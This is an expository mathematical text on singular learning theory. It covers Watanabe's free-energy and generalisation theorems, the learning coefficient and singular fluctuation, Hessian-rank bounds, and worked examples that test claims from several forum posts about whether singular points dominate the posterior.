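where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are independent standard normal variables. Approaching the origin from different directions gives different limits, so ξ_n has no value there as a function of w₁ and w₂. As a function of r and θ it is perfectly smooth, because these coordinates replace the origin by a whole circle of directions. They are the same coordinates that put this loss into monomial form.

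Hironaka's theorem supplies such coordinates u for every analytic K. In them K is a product of even powers, and its square root, up to sign, is a monomial that Watanabe writes u^k. For ξ_n to make sense where u^k is zero, f itself must be divisible by u^k. Watanabe guarantees this with a condition called relatively finite variance: for some constant c₀ and every w in W,

E[f(X, w)²] ≤ c₀ · K(w).

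The left side must then vanish at least as fast as K, which forces f(x, w) = a(x, u)·u^k with a analytic in u. The factor u^k cancels, and ξ_n becomes n^(−1/2) times the sum of u^k − a(Xᵢ, u). The terms of this sum are independent with mean zero, even on the optimal set. As n grows, ξ_n approaches a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Because the coordinates lie in a closed and bounded set, the largest value of that function is finite. For any probability below 1, some B that doesn't depend on n works with at least that probability.

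Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory*, uses a closely related condition and calls it "renormalizable", a term from physics. With t = nK, the weight of each parameter becomes e^(−t+√t·ξ_n), where n appears only through ξ_n, which converges in distribution. Otherwise, n enters only through the prior mass at each level, which contributes n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1).

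### Watanabe's free-energy theorem

Watanabe states the theorem in his 2012 paper for independent data from q under four conditions:

- The parameter set W is closed and bounded, has an interior, and has a boundary defined by finitely many analytic functions.
- The prior is a nonnegative analytic function times a positive smooth one.
- The log density ratio f(x, w) is analytic in w on an open set containing W, with enough finite moments under q.
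- The log density ratio has relatively finite variance.

Then

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + R_n,

where the distribution of R_n approaches a fixed limit as n grows. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, restate the theorem for data with finitely many possible values and add a requirement that is easy to overlook. For every ε, the prior must give some mass to parameters whose excess loss is positive but at most ε. Otherwise the zeta function may have no pole and λ is undefined.

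The first term of the formula, nL_n(w₀), is random and much noisier than the rest. If X is standard normal and w₀ is the correct parameter, its standard deviation is √(n/2). At n = 10,000 that is 71, while λ log n with λ = ½ is 4.6. The theorem can isolate λ log n only because F_n contains the same noise, which cancels when nL_n(w₀) is subtracted. A loose reading might replace nL_n(w₀) with nL(w₀), but then the noise would not cancel and would be much larger than λ log n.

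The parameter that training finds also differs from w₀. In a regular model that can reproduce q, nL_n is lower at the best-fitting parameter ŵ than at w₀, by d/2 on average. Watanabe notes that the gap is much larger in singular models. It stays bounded as n grows, so it doesn't affect the coefficient of log n, but he advises against replacing one baseline with the other when evaluating a singular model.

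The remainder R_n is bounded only in the limit. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes the lack of explicit control at a finite sample size and develops a non-asymptotic version. The remainder's size matters a good deal in large models.

The variance condition holds if the model can reproduce q exactly or if q is regular for it, meaning that a single parameter is optimal and the loss there has an invertible second-derivative matrix. The condition is not guaranteed for a singular model that cannot reproduce q, and a neural network trained on real data is usually such a model. In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland lists this among his own objections to the theory and describes the case where the condition fails as "novel territory".

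The gap also appears when researchers apply the formula near one local minimum. If a better minimum exists elsewhere, the best distribution in the neighbourhood is not q, even when the full model contains q. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, therefore assumes a version of the variance condition at local minima that are not global.

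### A circle of equally good models

The formula can go badly wrong, as a small example shows. Suppose the data are standard normal in the plane, the model is a unit-variance normal distribution with mean μ(w) = (cos w, sin w), and the prior is uniform on the circle. The expected loss depends only on the distance between the true mean and the model's mean, which is 1 for every w. So K is zero everywhere, V(ε) is 1 for every positive ε, and Z(n) is 1. The naive coefficient of log n is therefore 0, and there is no pole to determine λ.

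Write S for the sum of the data vectors and R for its length. The only part of nL_n(w) that varies with w is −S·μ(w), so

F_n − nL_n(w₀) = S·μ(w₀) − log[(1/2π) ∫ e^(S·μ(w)) dw].

The length R averages √(πn/2), which is 125 at n = 10,000. For R this large, the last logarithm is very nearly R − ½ log(2πR). If α is the angle between S and μ(w₀),

F_n − nL_n(w₀) ≈ R cos α − R + ½ log(2πR).

With R = 125, this is about +3 if S points towards μ(w₀) and about −247 if it points the opposite way. Over repeated samples of 10,000 points, the average is about −122 and the standard deviation about 120, whereas the expected-loss calculation predicts zero.

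The sum of the data leans in some direction by chance. All directions are equally good in truth, but the posterior concentrates on an arc around that one. The arc's width is of order n^(−1/4), so even the logarithmic term doesn't match the volume, because ½ log(2πR) contains ¼ log n although V never shrinks.

The variance condition fails because f(X, w) = X·(μ(w₀) − μ(w)) has positive variance at every point w on the circle other than w₀, even though K(w) is zero there. More generally, the condition forces all optimal parameters to give the same distribution, as Troiani and Murfet point out. The flat directions of a redundant neural network are consistent with this condition as long as moving along them leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The circle is also flat, but moving around it changes the predictions.

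Nagayasu and Watanabe find that, when there are finitely many optimal distributions, the average free energy is nL(w₀) − b√n plus logarithmic terms, with b positive. Their example fits a single sigmoid unit to a symmetric, trapezoid-shaped function. A rising curve and its mirror image fit equally well but make different predictions. They ran simulations with 100 to 600 data points. As n increased, the difference between the computed free energy and the formula stayed at the same order of magnitude, as expected if the formula omits only a bounded term.

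### When only one parameter is optimal

The condition can fail even without a tie. In Watanabe's 2010 example, the data are again standard normal in the plane, and the model's mean is (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). Its squared distance from the origin is 1 + a⁴, so the curve of means stays close to the unit circle near a = 0 and moves away from it as |a| grows. Only a = 0 is optimal, the excess loss is a⁴/2, and the volume exponent is 1/4.

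The predictions, however, move in proportion to a, so the noise in nK_n is about √n·|a|, while the signal is na⁴/2. The two are comparable when a is of order n^(−1/6), and both are then of order n^(1/3). At n = 10,000, a fluctuation of one standard deviation lowers the free energy by about 13, while λ log n is 2.3.

In both examples, the set of means bends around the truth, so the model can change its predictions substantially while hardly changing its distance from the truth. With squared error, the same can happen in the set of functions that a network can compute. It cannot happen if that set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Moving a distance δ within a convex set, starting from the point closest to the truth, raises the squared distance to the truth by at least δ². The functions computed by networks of fixed width generally do not form a convex set,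 so this bound need not hold for them.

### From the whole sample to the next prediction

The free energy also determines how well Bayesian prediction works on new data. The Bayesian predictive distribution averages p(x|w) over the posterior. The density it assigns to the next data point is Z_{n+1}/Z_n, so its loss on that point is F_{n+1} − F_n. If G_n denotes the expected loss of this predictor on a new point, then on average over data sets

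E[G_n] = E[F_{n+1}] − E[F_n].

This identity is exact for every n and needs none of the theorem's conditions, provided that the averages exist. It shows that F_n is the total loss of a forecaster who predicts each data point from the ones before it. The term λ log n is the leading part of the total extra loss from not knowing w₀ at the start.

F_n is the length of an encoding of the data, measured in nats (1/log 2 bits each). Troiani and Murfet use this to connect λ with the Solomonoff distribution, which weights each program that could have produced a string by the program's length. For any computable Bayesian model, they construct a fixed program that, given random bits, produces each data set with probability Z_n, up to a factor of about 5. The code length under the Solomonoff distribution is therefore at most F_n plus a constant, and this upper bound includes the term λ log n.

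Now put the theorem's expansion into the identity. The difference between λ log(n+1) and λ log n is about λ/n, which suggests

E[G_n] ≈ L(w₀) + λ/n.

For the normal distribution with unknown mean and an effectively flat prior, a direct calculation gives an average excess loss of ½ log(1 + 1/n). This is exactly ½ log(n + 1) − ½ log n, and it is close to λ/n with λ = ½. Hoogland uses the same argument in his essay, remarking that, apart from n being discrete, the expected generalisation loss is "just a derivative" of the free energy.

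### Why a theorem has to replace the subtraction

The remainder in the expansion of E[F_n] tends to zero, but its change from n to n + 1 can still be much larger than λ/n, the approximate change in λ log n. For example, if the remainder were (−1)ⁿ/√n, its successive values would differ by about 2/√n, or 0.02 at n = 10,000. With λ = ½, λ/n is 0.00005, which is 400 times smaller.

Subtraction does identify the coefficient of a 1/n law once something else has shown that the law exists. If the average excess loss behaves like A/n for some constant A, then adding it up over the sample gives A log n, and A must equal λ. In deriving the generalisation loss, Nagayasu and Watanabe explicitly assume that it has an asymptotic expansion.

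Watanabe proves the law by working with the posterior in resolved coordinates, without subtracting free energies. For large n, the rescaled excess loss t = nK has a posterior weight proportional to t^(λ−1)·e^(−t+√t·ξ), where ξ is the limiting Gaussian process. Integrating by parts in t shows that the posterior mean of t is λ plus half the posterior mean of √t·ξ. The average of this second term over data sets is ν, the singular fluctuation, which is built from the posterior variance of the log-likelihood. A single parameter drawn from the posterior therefore has an average excess loss of (λ + ν)/n.

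The Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of many such parameters. This lowers the loss by half the posterior variance of the log-likelihood, which comes to ν/n on average. The two contributions of ν cancel, leaving

E[G_n] = L(w₀) + λ/n + o(1/n),

where o(1/n) stands for terms that become negligible compared with 1/n. In the normal example ν is also ½, so a single draw from the posterior costs about 1/n and the full average costs half as much.

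Nagayasu and Watanabe also quote a more precise form of the law, which adds the term −(m−1)/(n log n). For λ = ½ and m = 2, that term lowers the predicted excess loss at n = 10,000 by about a fifth.

The cancellation of ν depends on using the ordinary posterior. Raising the likelihood to a power β before applying Bayes' rule changes Watanabe's formula for the average excess loss to ((λ − ν)/β + ν)/n, which equals λ/n at β = 1 but generally not otherwise. Even at β = 1, the Bayesian predictor's average training loss still depends on ν, since it equals L(w₀) + (λ − 2ν)/n. The average gap between test and training loss is therefore 2ν/n, as *Dead Directions* (2026) also records, so a small λ does not by itself imply a small gap.

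The λ/n law also relies on the variance condition. In Watanabe's planar example with a single optimal parameter, the average loss on new data differs from L(w₀) by an amount of order n^(−2/3). On the circle, the average loss is about L(w₀) − 0.63/√n. The predictor does better than any single parameter because averaging over an arc pulls the predictor's mean slightly inside the circle, towards the truth. As the sample size grows, the arc narrows and this advantage shrinks, so the average loss rises.

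## Is the learning coefficient half the number of parameters that matter?

The learning coefficient λ is half the number of parameters that matter if every direction in parameter space either raises the loss quadratically or leaves it unchanged. In other cases 2λ is still a definite number, but some parameters count as fractions, and the total depends on the data distribution and the prior as well as on the model. A second coefficient, the singular fluctuation ν, could equally be read as half a parameter count.

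### Where the count is exact

Suppose that near every optimal parameter some choice of coordinates gives

K = c₁u₁² + ··· + c_r u_r²,

with positive constants c₁, …, c_r, while the other d − r coordinates have no effect. The near-optimal region then has a width of order √ε in r directions and its full width in the rest. Its volume shrinks like ε^(r/2), so λ = r/2. A regular model has r = d. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, use the term "minimally singular" for the case r < d.

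For example, the model y = (a + b)x plus noise has two parameters, but only their sum affects the prediction, so λ = ½. The free directions can also follow a curve. If the model is y = abx and the true slope is 1, the optimal parameters form the hyperbola ab = 1. The loss is constant along the hyperbola and rises quadratically as the parameters move off it, so λ is again ½.

Graziani proves a general version for polynomial networks. If the matrix of first derivatives of the network's function with respect to its parameters has its maximum rank k at every optimal parameter, then λ = k/2 and m = 1. This holds even where the set of functions that the network can compute crosses itself. For example, if a single parameter moves the mean of a normal distribution along a figure of eight and the true mean is at the crossing, two parameter values are optimal. Each is an ordinary quadratic minimum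 of the loss, so λ is still ½.

Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, measures how far BIC goes wrong in the exact case. The model is a linear regression with six parameters that affect the prediction only through a matrix of rank r, so 6 − r directions are free and λ = r/2. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the marginal likelihood has a closed form. BIC charges (d/2) log n instead of λ log n, so its value for the log marginal likelihood should be too low by (d/2 − λ) log n, give or take a bounded amount. Rao fitted the slope of the error against log n, first for BIC and then for the same formula with λ in place of d/2:

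| Rank r | Predicted BIC slope | Measured BIC slope | Measured slope with λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −2.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −1.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.49 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.98 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The negative slopes in the experiment are correct, but Rao's written proposition gives the error a positive sign. For r = 1 and n = 10,000, BIC understates the marginal likelihood by a factor of order n^2.5, or ten billion.

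BIC also depends on how we write the model down. Rao described the same three-dimensional linear model with three coordinates and then with six. The exact log marginal likelihoods were −297.53 and −297.76, while BIC gave −293.80 and −301.75. Replacing half the parameter count in BIC with λ gave −293.80 both times.

### Independent blocks add

Suppose that the parameters split into two blocks, a and b, with independent priors and an excess loss K_a(a) + K_b(b). Then e^(−nK) is a product of a factor for each block, and so is its integral:

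Z(n) = Z_a(n) · Z_b(n).

Each factor behaves like a constant times n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), with its own λ and m. Multiplying the two factors gives λ = λ_a + λ_b and m = m_a + m_b − 1. Lin proves the rule this way.

The excess loss splits like this when the blocks model separate, independent data, but parts of one network usually interact. If a network's output is f_a + f_b and the true function is zero, the squared error contains the cross term 2f_a f_b, and the rule applies only if this term averages to zero over the data. The term does average to zero for y = ax + bz with uncorrelated inputs x and z, so λ = ½ + ½ = 1. If z always equals x, the model becomes y = (a + b)x and λ drops to ½. The coefficients of a network's units or layers therefore don't generally add up to the coefficient of the network.

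If the two losses multiply instead, Lin's rule gives the smaller of the two coefficients. An example is the model y = v(w₁x₁ + ··· + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀), with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a true function of zero. Its excess loss is proportional to v²(w₁² + ··· + w₁₀₀²), so λ is ½, the smaller of ½ and 50. Thus 2λ is 1, although the model has 101 parameters.

### Half a parameter

A normal distribution with mean w² and variance 1 has one parameter, w, which affects its predictions. If the true mean is zero, the excess loss is w⁴/2, so λ = ¼ and 2λ = ½. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is zero at w = 0, so counting parameters by its rank gives zero. The penalty in the free energy is ¼ log n, but a count of one would make it ½ log n and a count of zero would remove it.

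The fraction reflects how precisely the data determine the parameter. With n = 10,000 observations, the posterior width is of order n^(−1/2), or 0.01, for an ordinary parameter and n^(−1/4), or 0.1, for w. On a logarithmic scale, the data have narrowed w down half as far as an ordinary parameter. More generally, a parameter whose loss rises like w^(2k) counts as 1/k of a parameter.

Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, finds a formula for models that mix ordinary parameters with slower ones. Suppose that r parameters change the log-likelihood to first order and the other d − r change it only from order k onwards. If these k-th order changes are nonzero in every direction and none of them duplicates a first-order change, then

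2λ = r + (d − r)/k.

One of Kurumadani's examples is an equal mixture of two coins, each tossed twice, with probabilities of heads ½ + θ₁ − θ₂ and ½ + θ₂. The data come from a fair coin. Changing θ₁ shifts the average probability of heads, which changes the distribution to first order. When θ₁ is zero, changing θ₂ moves the two probabilities in opposite directions and changes the distribution only to second order. The leading terms of the excess loss are θ₁² + 8θ₂⁴, so λ = ¾ and the model has one and a half effective parameters.

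Murfet and colleagues acknowledge that a fractional count may be "disconcerting", but argue that 2λ is the only geometrically meaningful count near an optimal parameter, because of its connections with volume and generalisation error.

### An upper bound from the size of the optimal set

The dimension of the optimal set gives an upper bound on λ. Suppose the set contains a smooth piece of dimension d − c in the interior of the parameter set, where the prior is positive. Then λ ≤ c/2, where c is the codimension of the piece, or the number of independent directions that lead away from it.

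This is because the excess loss K is zero on the piece and can't be negative nearby, so its first derivatives are also zero on the piece. In coordinates where the piece is u₁ = ··· = u_c = 0, K is therefore at most a constant C times u₁² + ··· + u_c² close to the piece. Every point within √(ε/C) of the piece is then near-optimal. These points form a tube with volume of order ε^(c/2), so V(ε) can't shrink faster than ε^(c/2).

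The bound is exact if the loss is quadratic in all c directions, but it can be loose otherwise. For w₁²w₂⁴ the optimal set is a pair of lines, so c = 1 and the bound is ½, while λ is ¼.

Mathematicians have sharpened this approach by using more information about the loss near smooth pieces of the optimal set. λ is the smallest local learning coefficient on that set, so the local coefficient at any optimal point is an upper bound on λ. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, gives a formula for the local coefficient at many smooth points. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives bounds for networks with one hidden layer and a broad class of activation functions, but leaves deeper networks to future work.

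### Bounds from the Hessian

Lucius Bushnaq's 2024 post *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* uses only the Hessian at an optimal parameter. If its rank is r, the local learning coefficient there satisfies

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

Bushnaq describes the lower bound as known and proves the upper bound by rescaling the integral Z(n). A commenter outlines a proof of the lower bound, and the same steps lead to both. First, a standard result called the splitting lemma provides coordinates in which

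K = u₁² + ··· + u_r² + g(v₁, …, v_{d−r}),

where g is never negative and has no quadratic terms at the origin. By additivity, λ = r/2 + λ_g, where λ_g is the coefficient of g, or zero if g is zero everywhere nearby. Since λ_g can't be negative, this gives the lower bound.

The upper bound holds because g has no cubic terms either. A leading cubic term would change sign when v becomes −v, making g negative on one side. Near the origin, g is therefore at most a constant times |v|⁴. All points with |v| below a constant times ε^(1/4) have g < ε, and they fill a volume of order ε^((d−r)/4). So λ_g is at most (d − r)/4.

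Neither bound can be improved using only r and d, since K = u² attains the lower bound and K = u² + |v|⁴ attains the upper. The post's upper bound originally had 3 in place of 4, until Dmitry Vaintrob spotted the improvement. Bushnaq hadn't found the upper bound in the literature, but Graziani derives it, written as (d + r)/4, from a corollary in Lin's paper.

For a model with 10 parameters and a Hessian of rank 6, λ lies between 3 and 4, while d/2 is 5. The interval is much wider when most directions are flat. With a million parameters and rank 10,000, λ can be anywhere between 5,000 and 252,500, so the largest possible count of parameters that matter is about 50 times the smallest. As the rank becomes small relative to d, the upper bound approaches d/4, half the trivial bound of d/2. Bushnaq's remark that the Hessian can give "a pretty good idea" of λ is fair mainly when few of its eigenvalues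 are zero, a qualification the post itself makes.

The interval narrows if we also know how many flat directions are completely free. Suppose that the optimal set has a smooth piece of codimension c and that the Hessian has rank r all along it. The same argument, applied only to the directions that leave the piece, gives

λ ≤ r/2 + (c − r)/4.

If 900,000 of the million directions are free, c is 100,000 and the upper bound falls from 252,500 to 27,500.

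The rank is also hard to determine in practice. *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra et al., 2024) notes that the computed Hessian of a real network will almost certainly have full rank, with many tiny but nonzero eigenvalues. The count therefore depends on a chosen cutoff below which eigenvalues are treated as zero, and the bounds then apply to a loss with those small curvatures removed.

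### One model, several counts

In a regular model, λ is d/2 under any prior that is positive at the optimum, so 2λ is the number of parameters, but in a singular model 2λ can change with the true distribution and the prior.

For the normal distribution with mean w², 2λ depends on the true mean. If the true mean is 0, 2λ is ½. If it is 1, the optimal parameters are 1 and −1, the loss is quadratic near each of them, and 2λ is 1. The prior can also raise 2λ from ½ to 1. This happens when the true mean is 0 and the prior density is proportional to |w| near zero, because the interval |w| < ε^(1/4) then has mass of order ε^(1/2).

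A larger example comes from factor analysis, which explains the correlations among p measured variables by k hidden factors. The parameters are p noise variances and pk loadings, which say how strongly each factor affects each variable. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, prove that, if the data come from a typical distribution with r ≤ k factors and the prior is smooth and positive,

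λ = (p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1))/4.

With ten variables and three factors, the model has 40 parameters, of which ten are variances and 30 are loadings. The count 2λ is 25 if the true distribution has no factors, 29 if it has one, 33 if it has two and 37 if it has three. With three true factors, the count is three below 40 because three directions only rotate the factors, which leaves the distribution unchanged. With no true factors, the variances count fully, but the loadings affect the distribution only through products of pairs, so each counts as half a parameter and the total is 10 + 15 = 25. In this case the Hessian has rank 10, and λ = 12.5 equals the upper bound (40 + 10)/4.

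Murfet and colleagues tested how λ depends on the true function, using a ReLU network with two inputs, five hidden units and 21 parameters. They built true functions from three, four or five ReLU units arranged symmetrically around the origin, and estimated λ from 1,000 data points. The estimates rose with the number of units in the true function, from 0.526 to 0.540 to 0.555. They had predicted an increase, but each step was smaller than the standard deviations of the first two estimates.

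These estimates can't be close to the true λ. In the five-unit function, each unit bends the output along a different line. The derivatives of the output with respect to one unit's parameters span three independent functions, and the added constant contributes one more, so the Hessian has rank 16. By the lower bound, λ is at least 8. The other five directions are rescalings that leave the function unchanged, so λ is exactly 8. Murfet and colleagues also calculated 8 by assuming a quadratic loss, and took the estimate of 0.555 as evidence that the loss near the optimal set wasn't quadratic. More likely, the sampled networks did not yet match the shape of the true function. The prior was very wide, with a standard deviation of 50 for each parameter. If the sampler mostly visited networks with a nearly constant output, the only parameter that mattered was the constant, which would give an estimate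 near ½.

Researchers have also measured different counts for one trained network on different kinds of text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) estimates coefficients for individual attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. On computer code, changing the weights of some of the "multigram" heads affected the loss much less than changing those of the induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. These are useful measurements of which weights matter for which data, but they stretch the definition of λ, because training minimised the loss on a mixture of texts and the trained weights need not minimise the loss on code alone.

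### The singular fluctuation

The singular fluctuation ν measures how much the model's fit to individual data points varies across the posterior. The posterior variance of log p(Xᵢ|w), summed over the n observations Xᵢ and averaged over data sets, tends to 2ν as n grows. The sum is also the complexity penalty in WAIC, Watanabe's criterion for estimating the loss on new data from the training loss. Plummer (2025) concludes in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* that WAIC estimates the size of a fluctuation and not a dimension.

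If a model is regular and can reproduce q, then ν = λ = d/2, and both 2λ and 2ν equal the number of parameters. In general they differ. Watanabe (2009), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, shows that if q is regular for a model that can't reproduce it, λ is still d/2 but

ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹).

Here J is the Hessian of the expected loss at w₀, I is the matrix of average products of the first derivatives of log p, and tr adds up the diagonal entries.

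A normal model with unknown mean w and fixed variance 1 has one parameter. If the data have mean w₀ and variance 4, the excess loss is (w − w₀)²/2, so λ = ½. The posterior variance of w is about 1/n, and the log-likelihood of Xᵢ changes with w at a rate of about Xᵢ − w₀, so the posterior variance of that log-likelihood is about (Xᵢ − w₀)²/n. Summed over the n data points, these variances come to about 4, so ν = 2. The parameter count is therefore one by 2λ but four by 2ν.

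The difference affects prediction because the average excess loss is (λ + ν)/n for a single posterior draw but λ/n for the Bayesian predictor. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 2007) established how these errors relate to their training counterparts in singular models. In the example, the squared distance from the sample mean to w₀ averages 4/n, and a posterior draw adds another 1/n. The excess loss is half the total, 2.5/n, which matches (λ + ν)/n.

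In the singular model with mean w² and true mean 0, ν is smaller than λ. Numerical integration over the limiting posterior gives ν ≈ 0.17, compared with λ = 0.25. The three one-parameter models compare as follows:

| Model | True distribution | 2λ | 2ν | n × excess loss of one draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean w, variance 1 | Mean 0, variance 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean w, variance 1 | Mean 0, variance 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
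| Mean w², variance 1 | Mean 0, variance 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The term "effective number of parameters" is therefore ambiguous, and statisticians have proposed other definitions. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* discusses one by Andrew Gelman and colleagues, which is twice the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood. Half of this number tends on average to λ + ν′(1), where ν′(1) is the derivative of ν at β = 1 and β is the power to which the likelihood is raised.

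The variance of the total is easy to confuse with the sum of variances in WAIC, but the two can differ. In the example with variance 4, the sum of the variances is about 4, while the variance of the total is ½. Plummer equates the two to interpret ν as a specific heat, the physical measure of how strongly a system's energy fluctuates. *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) describes the geometrical meaning of ν as still unknown.

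## Does the most singular point hold most of the good parameters?

As the tolerance shrinks to zero, the most singular point does hold most of the good parameters, if "most singular" means having the smallest local learning coefficient, with ties going to the higher multiplicity. Popular accounts usually mean a point where valleys of optimal parameters cross. A crossing may have the same coefficient as the valleys that meet there, and its share of the near-optimal volume then grows extremely slowly as the tolerance shrinks.

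### Counting valleys

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) summarises the theory by counting the directions in which a model's parameters can move without changing its function. If a model with ten parameters has a one-dimensional valley along which its function stays the same, its effective dimension there is nine. Where two such valleys intersect, there are two such directions, so the effective dimension is eight. On this account, the posterior eventually concentrates at the intersections because they have the fewest effective parameters.

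A loss with ten parameters and two crossing valleys shows that the count is wrong:

K = w₁²w₂² + w₃² + ··· + w₁₀².

The optimal set consists of the w₁-axis and the w₂-axis. Away from the origin, the loss is quadratic in nine directions, so 2λ = 9 and the multiplicity is 1. At the origin, w₁²w₂² contributes ½ to λ and the eight squares contribute 4, so 2λ is again 9, but the multiplicity is 2.

The count fails because the two free directions can't be combined. From the origin, we can move along either axis without raising the loss, but moving diagonally, with w₁ = w₂ = t, raises it by t⁴. Two parameters would be redundant only if the whole plane were optimal.

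The exponent can fall when more valleys meet. For K = w₁²w₂²(w₁ − w₂)², three lines of optimal parameters meet at the origin. In polar coordinates this loss is r⁶ times a function of the angle, which gives λ = 2/6 = 1/3 at the origin, compared with 1/2 elsewhere on the lines. Subtracting one parameter per valley from the original two would give a parameter count of −1, but 2λ is 2/3.

A point can also be more singular than its neighbours without lying at a crossing. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* studies the loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², whose optimal set is the single line w₁ = 0. The local coefficient is 1/3 at the origin, where the loss is flatter, and 1/2 elsewhere on the line.

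### How slowly a crossing takes over

For K = w₁²w₂² on the square [−1, 1]², the near-optimal area is 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε). The same calculation on the smaller square [−0.1, 0.1]² gives 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε − 2 log 10), provided ε is below 10⁻⁴. Dividing the two gives the share of good parameters near the crossing:

1 − 2 log 10 / (1 + ½ log 1/ε).

This tends to 1, so in the limit the crossing does hold almost all of the good parameters. The table compares it with K = w²(w − 1)⁴ on an interval that contains both minima. The near-optimal interval around 0 has length about 2√ε and the one around 1 has length about 2ε^(1/4), so the two minima have different exponents.

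| Tolerance ε | w₁²w₂²: share in [−0.1, 0.1]² | w²(w − 1)⁴: share around w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 42% | 97% |
| 10⁻¹² | 69% | 99.9% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 81% | 99.999% |

The small square covers 1% of the parameter area and 10% of the length of the two valleys, so 42% of the good parameters is a disproportionately large share. But the share reaches 90% only when ε falls to about 10⁻³⁹, and 99% only at about 10⁻³⁹⁹. Weighting parameters by e^(−nK) instead of cutting them off at ε gives nearly the same shares. With a million data points, the small square holds 42% of the weight.

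The growth is slow because of the region's shape. At a distance t along a valley, the half-width is √ε/t, so the area between t and 10t is the same at every scale, as long as t is well above ε^(1/4), where the valleys merge. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 moves the merging point ten times closer to the origin, which adds one more equal portion of area to each arm there. As ε shrinks, the fixed square comes to contain nearly all the portions, but no single scale holds most of the area.

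### The forum exchange about this loss

Erdil (2023), *My impression of singular learning theory*, proposes a simpler, discrete account, in which the probability of learning a function depends on how many parameter settings implement it and how well it fits. A commenter on the post objected that this account can't distinguish between the optimal points of the same loss, w₁²w₂², because they all implement the zero function, whereas singular learning theory favours the origin.

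Erdil replied that the distinction reappears if nearly equal functions count as the same. Suppose the parameter plane has a grid with spacing h, and any slope w₁w₂ smaller in size than about η counts as zero. Every point in a disc of radius about √η around the origin then has a slope that counts as zero, and the disc contains roughly η/h² grid points. Erdil estimated that the rest of the valleys contribute only about √η/h grid points and concluded that almost all the grid points whose slope counts as zero are near the origin.

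That estimate loses a logarithm. At a distance t along an arm, the strip of parameters that count as zero has a width of about η/t, and each column of the grid contains about η/(th) of them. Adding up the columns from t = √η to t = 1 gives

(η/h²) · ½ log(1/η),

which is larger than the disc's contribution when η is small. If the cutoff is |w₁w₂| < η/2, the disc holds about 20% of the near-zero parameters at η = 0.002 and 11% at η = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The limit that Erdil takes, η/h² → 0, also goes the wrong way, since it makes the disc smaller than a grid cell. Erdil's conclusion is true for a neighbourhood of fixed size, but a disc that shrinks with η holds a vanishing share.

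In another argument in the thread, Erdil supposes that the loss is quadratic in r directions, where r is the rank of the Hessian, and cubic in the other d − r, which gives the exponent r/2 + (d − r)/3. For w₁²w₂² the Hessian has rank 1 on the valleys and rank 0 at the crossing, so the formula gives 5/6 and 2/3, but the true exponent is 1/2 in both places. The formula treats the free direction along a valley as cubic, and it assumes that the leading term at the crossing is cubic, which is impossible at a minimum.

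Erdil also asked why it matters which optimal parameter a network reaches if they all compute the same function. The commenter answered that training stops before it reaches an optimum exactly. An error of 0.01 in one parameter near (0, 1) can change the slope by 0.01, while an error of 0.01 in both parameters near the origin changes it by only 0.0001. In this example, how much a small error changes the slope depends on which optimum the network is near.

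### When the true slope is almost zero

The crossing exists only if the true slope is exactly zero. If it is a small positive number δ, the loss becomes (w₁w₂ − δ)², and the optimal set is a hyperbola that passes close to the origin without crossing itself. For tolerances well above δ², the near-optimal region looks much as before. Once ε is well below δ², it becomes a thin band around the hyperbola, and the share inside [−0.1, 0.1]² settles at

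1 − log 100 / log(1/δ).

That is 33% for δ = 0.001 and 67% for δ = 10⁻⁶. More data can't raise it further.

This is a small case of a general objection in Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Predictions based on a singularity apply in the limit only if the infinite-data loss has exactly that singularity, and a slight mismatch between model and truth can remove it. Some singularities, like the free direction along the hyperbola here, remain despite such a mismatch because they come from the architecture.

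### Crossings with a sharp corner

Skalse argues that intersections dominate only because the theory assumes an analytic loss and unlimited data. The argument uses the example of a non-analytic loss with two parameters and one point that is more singular than the rest. A random walk on this loss comes near that point more often than it comes near any other single optimum, but it spends most of its time elsewhere.

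A simple loss with this behaviour is K = min(w₁², w₂²). It has the same optimal set as w₁²w₂², but its near-optimal region consists of two straight bands of constant width 2√ε. The square [−0.1, 0.1]² holds about 10% of their area however small ε becomes. A small disc around the crossing contains about twice as much near-optimal area as a disc of the same size centred elsewhere on a band, because both bands pass through it instead of one.

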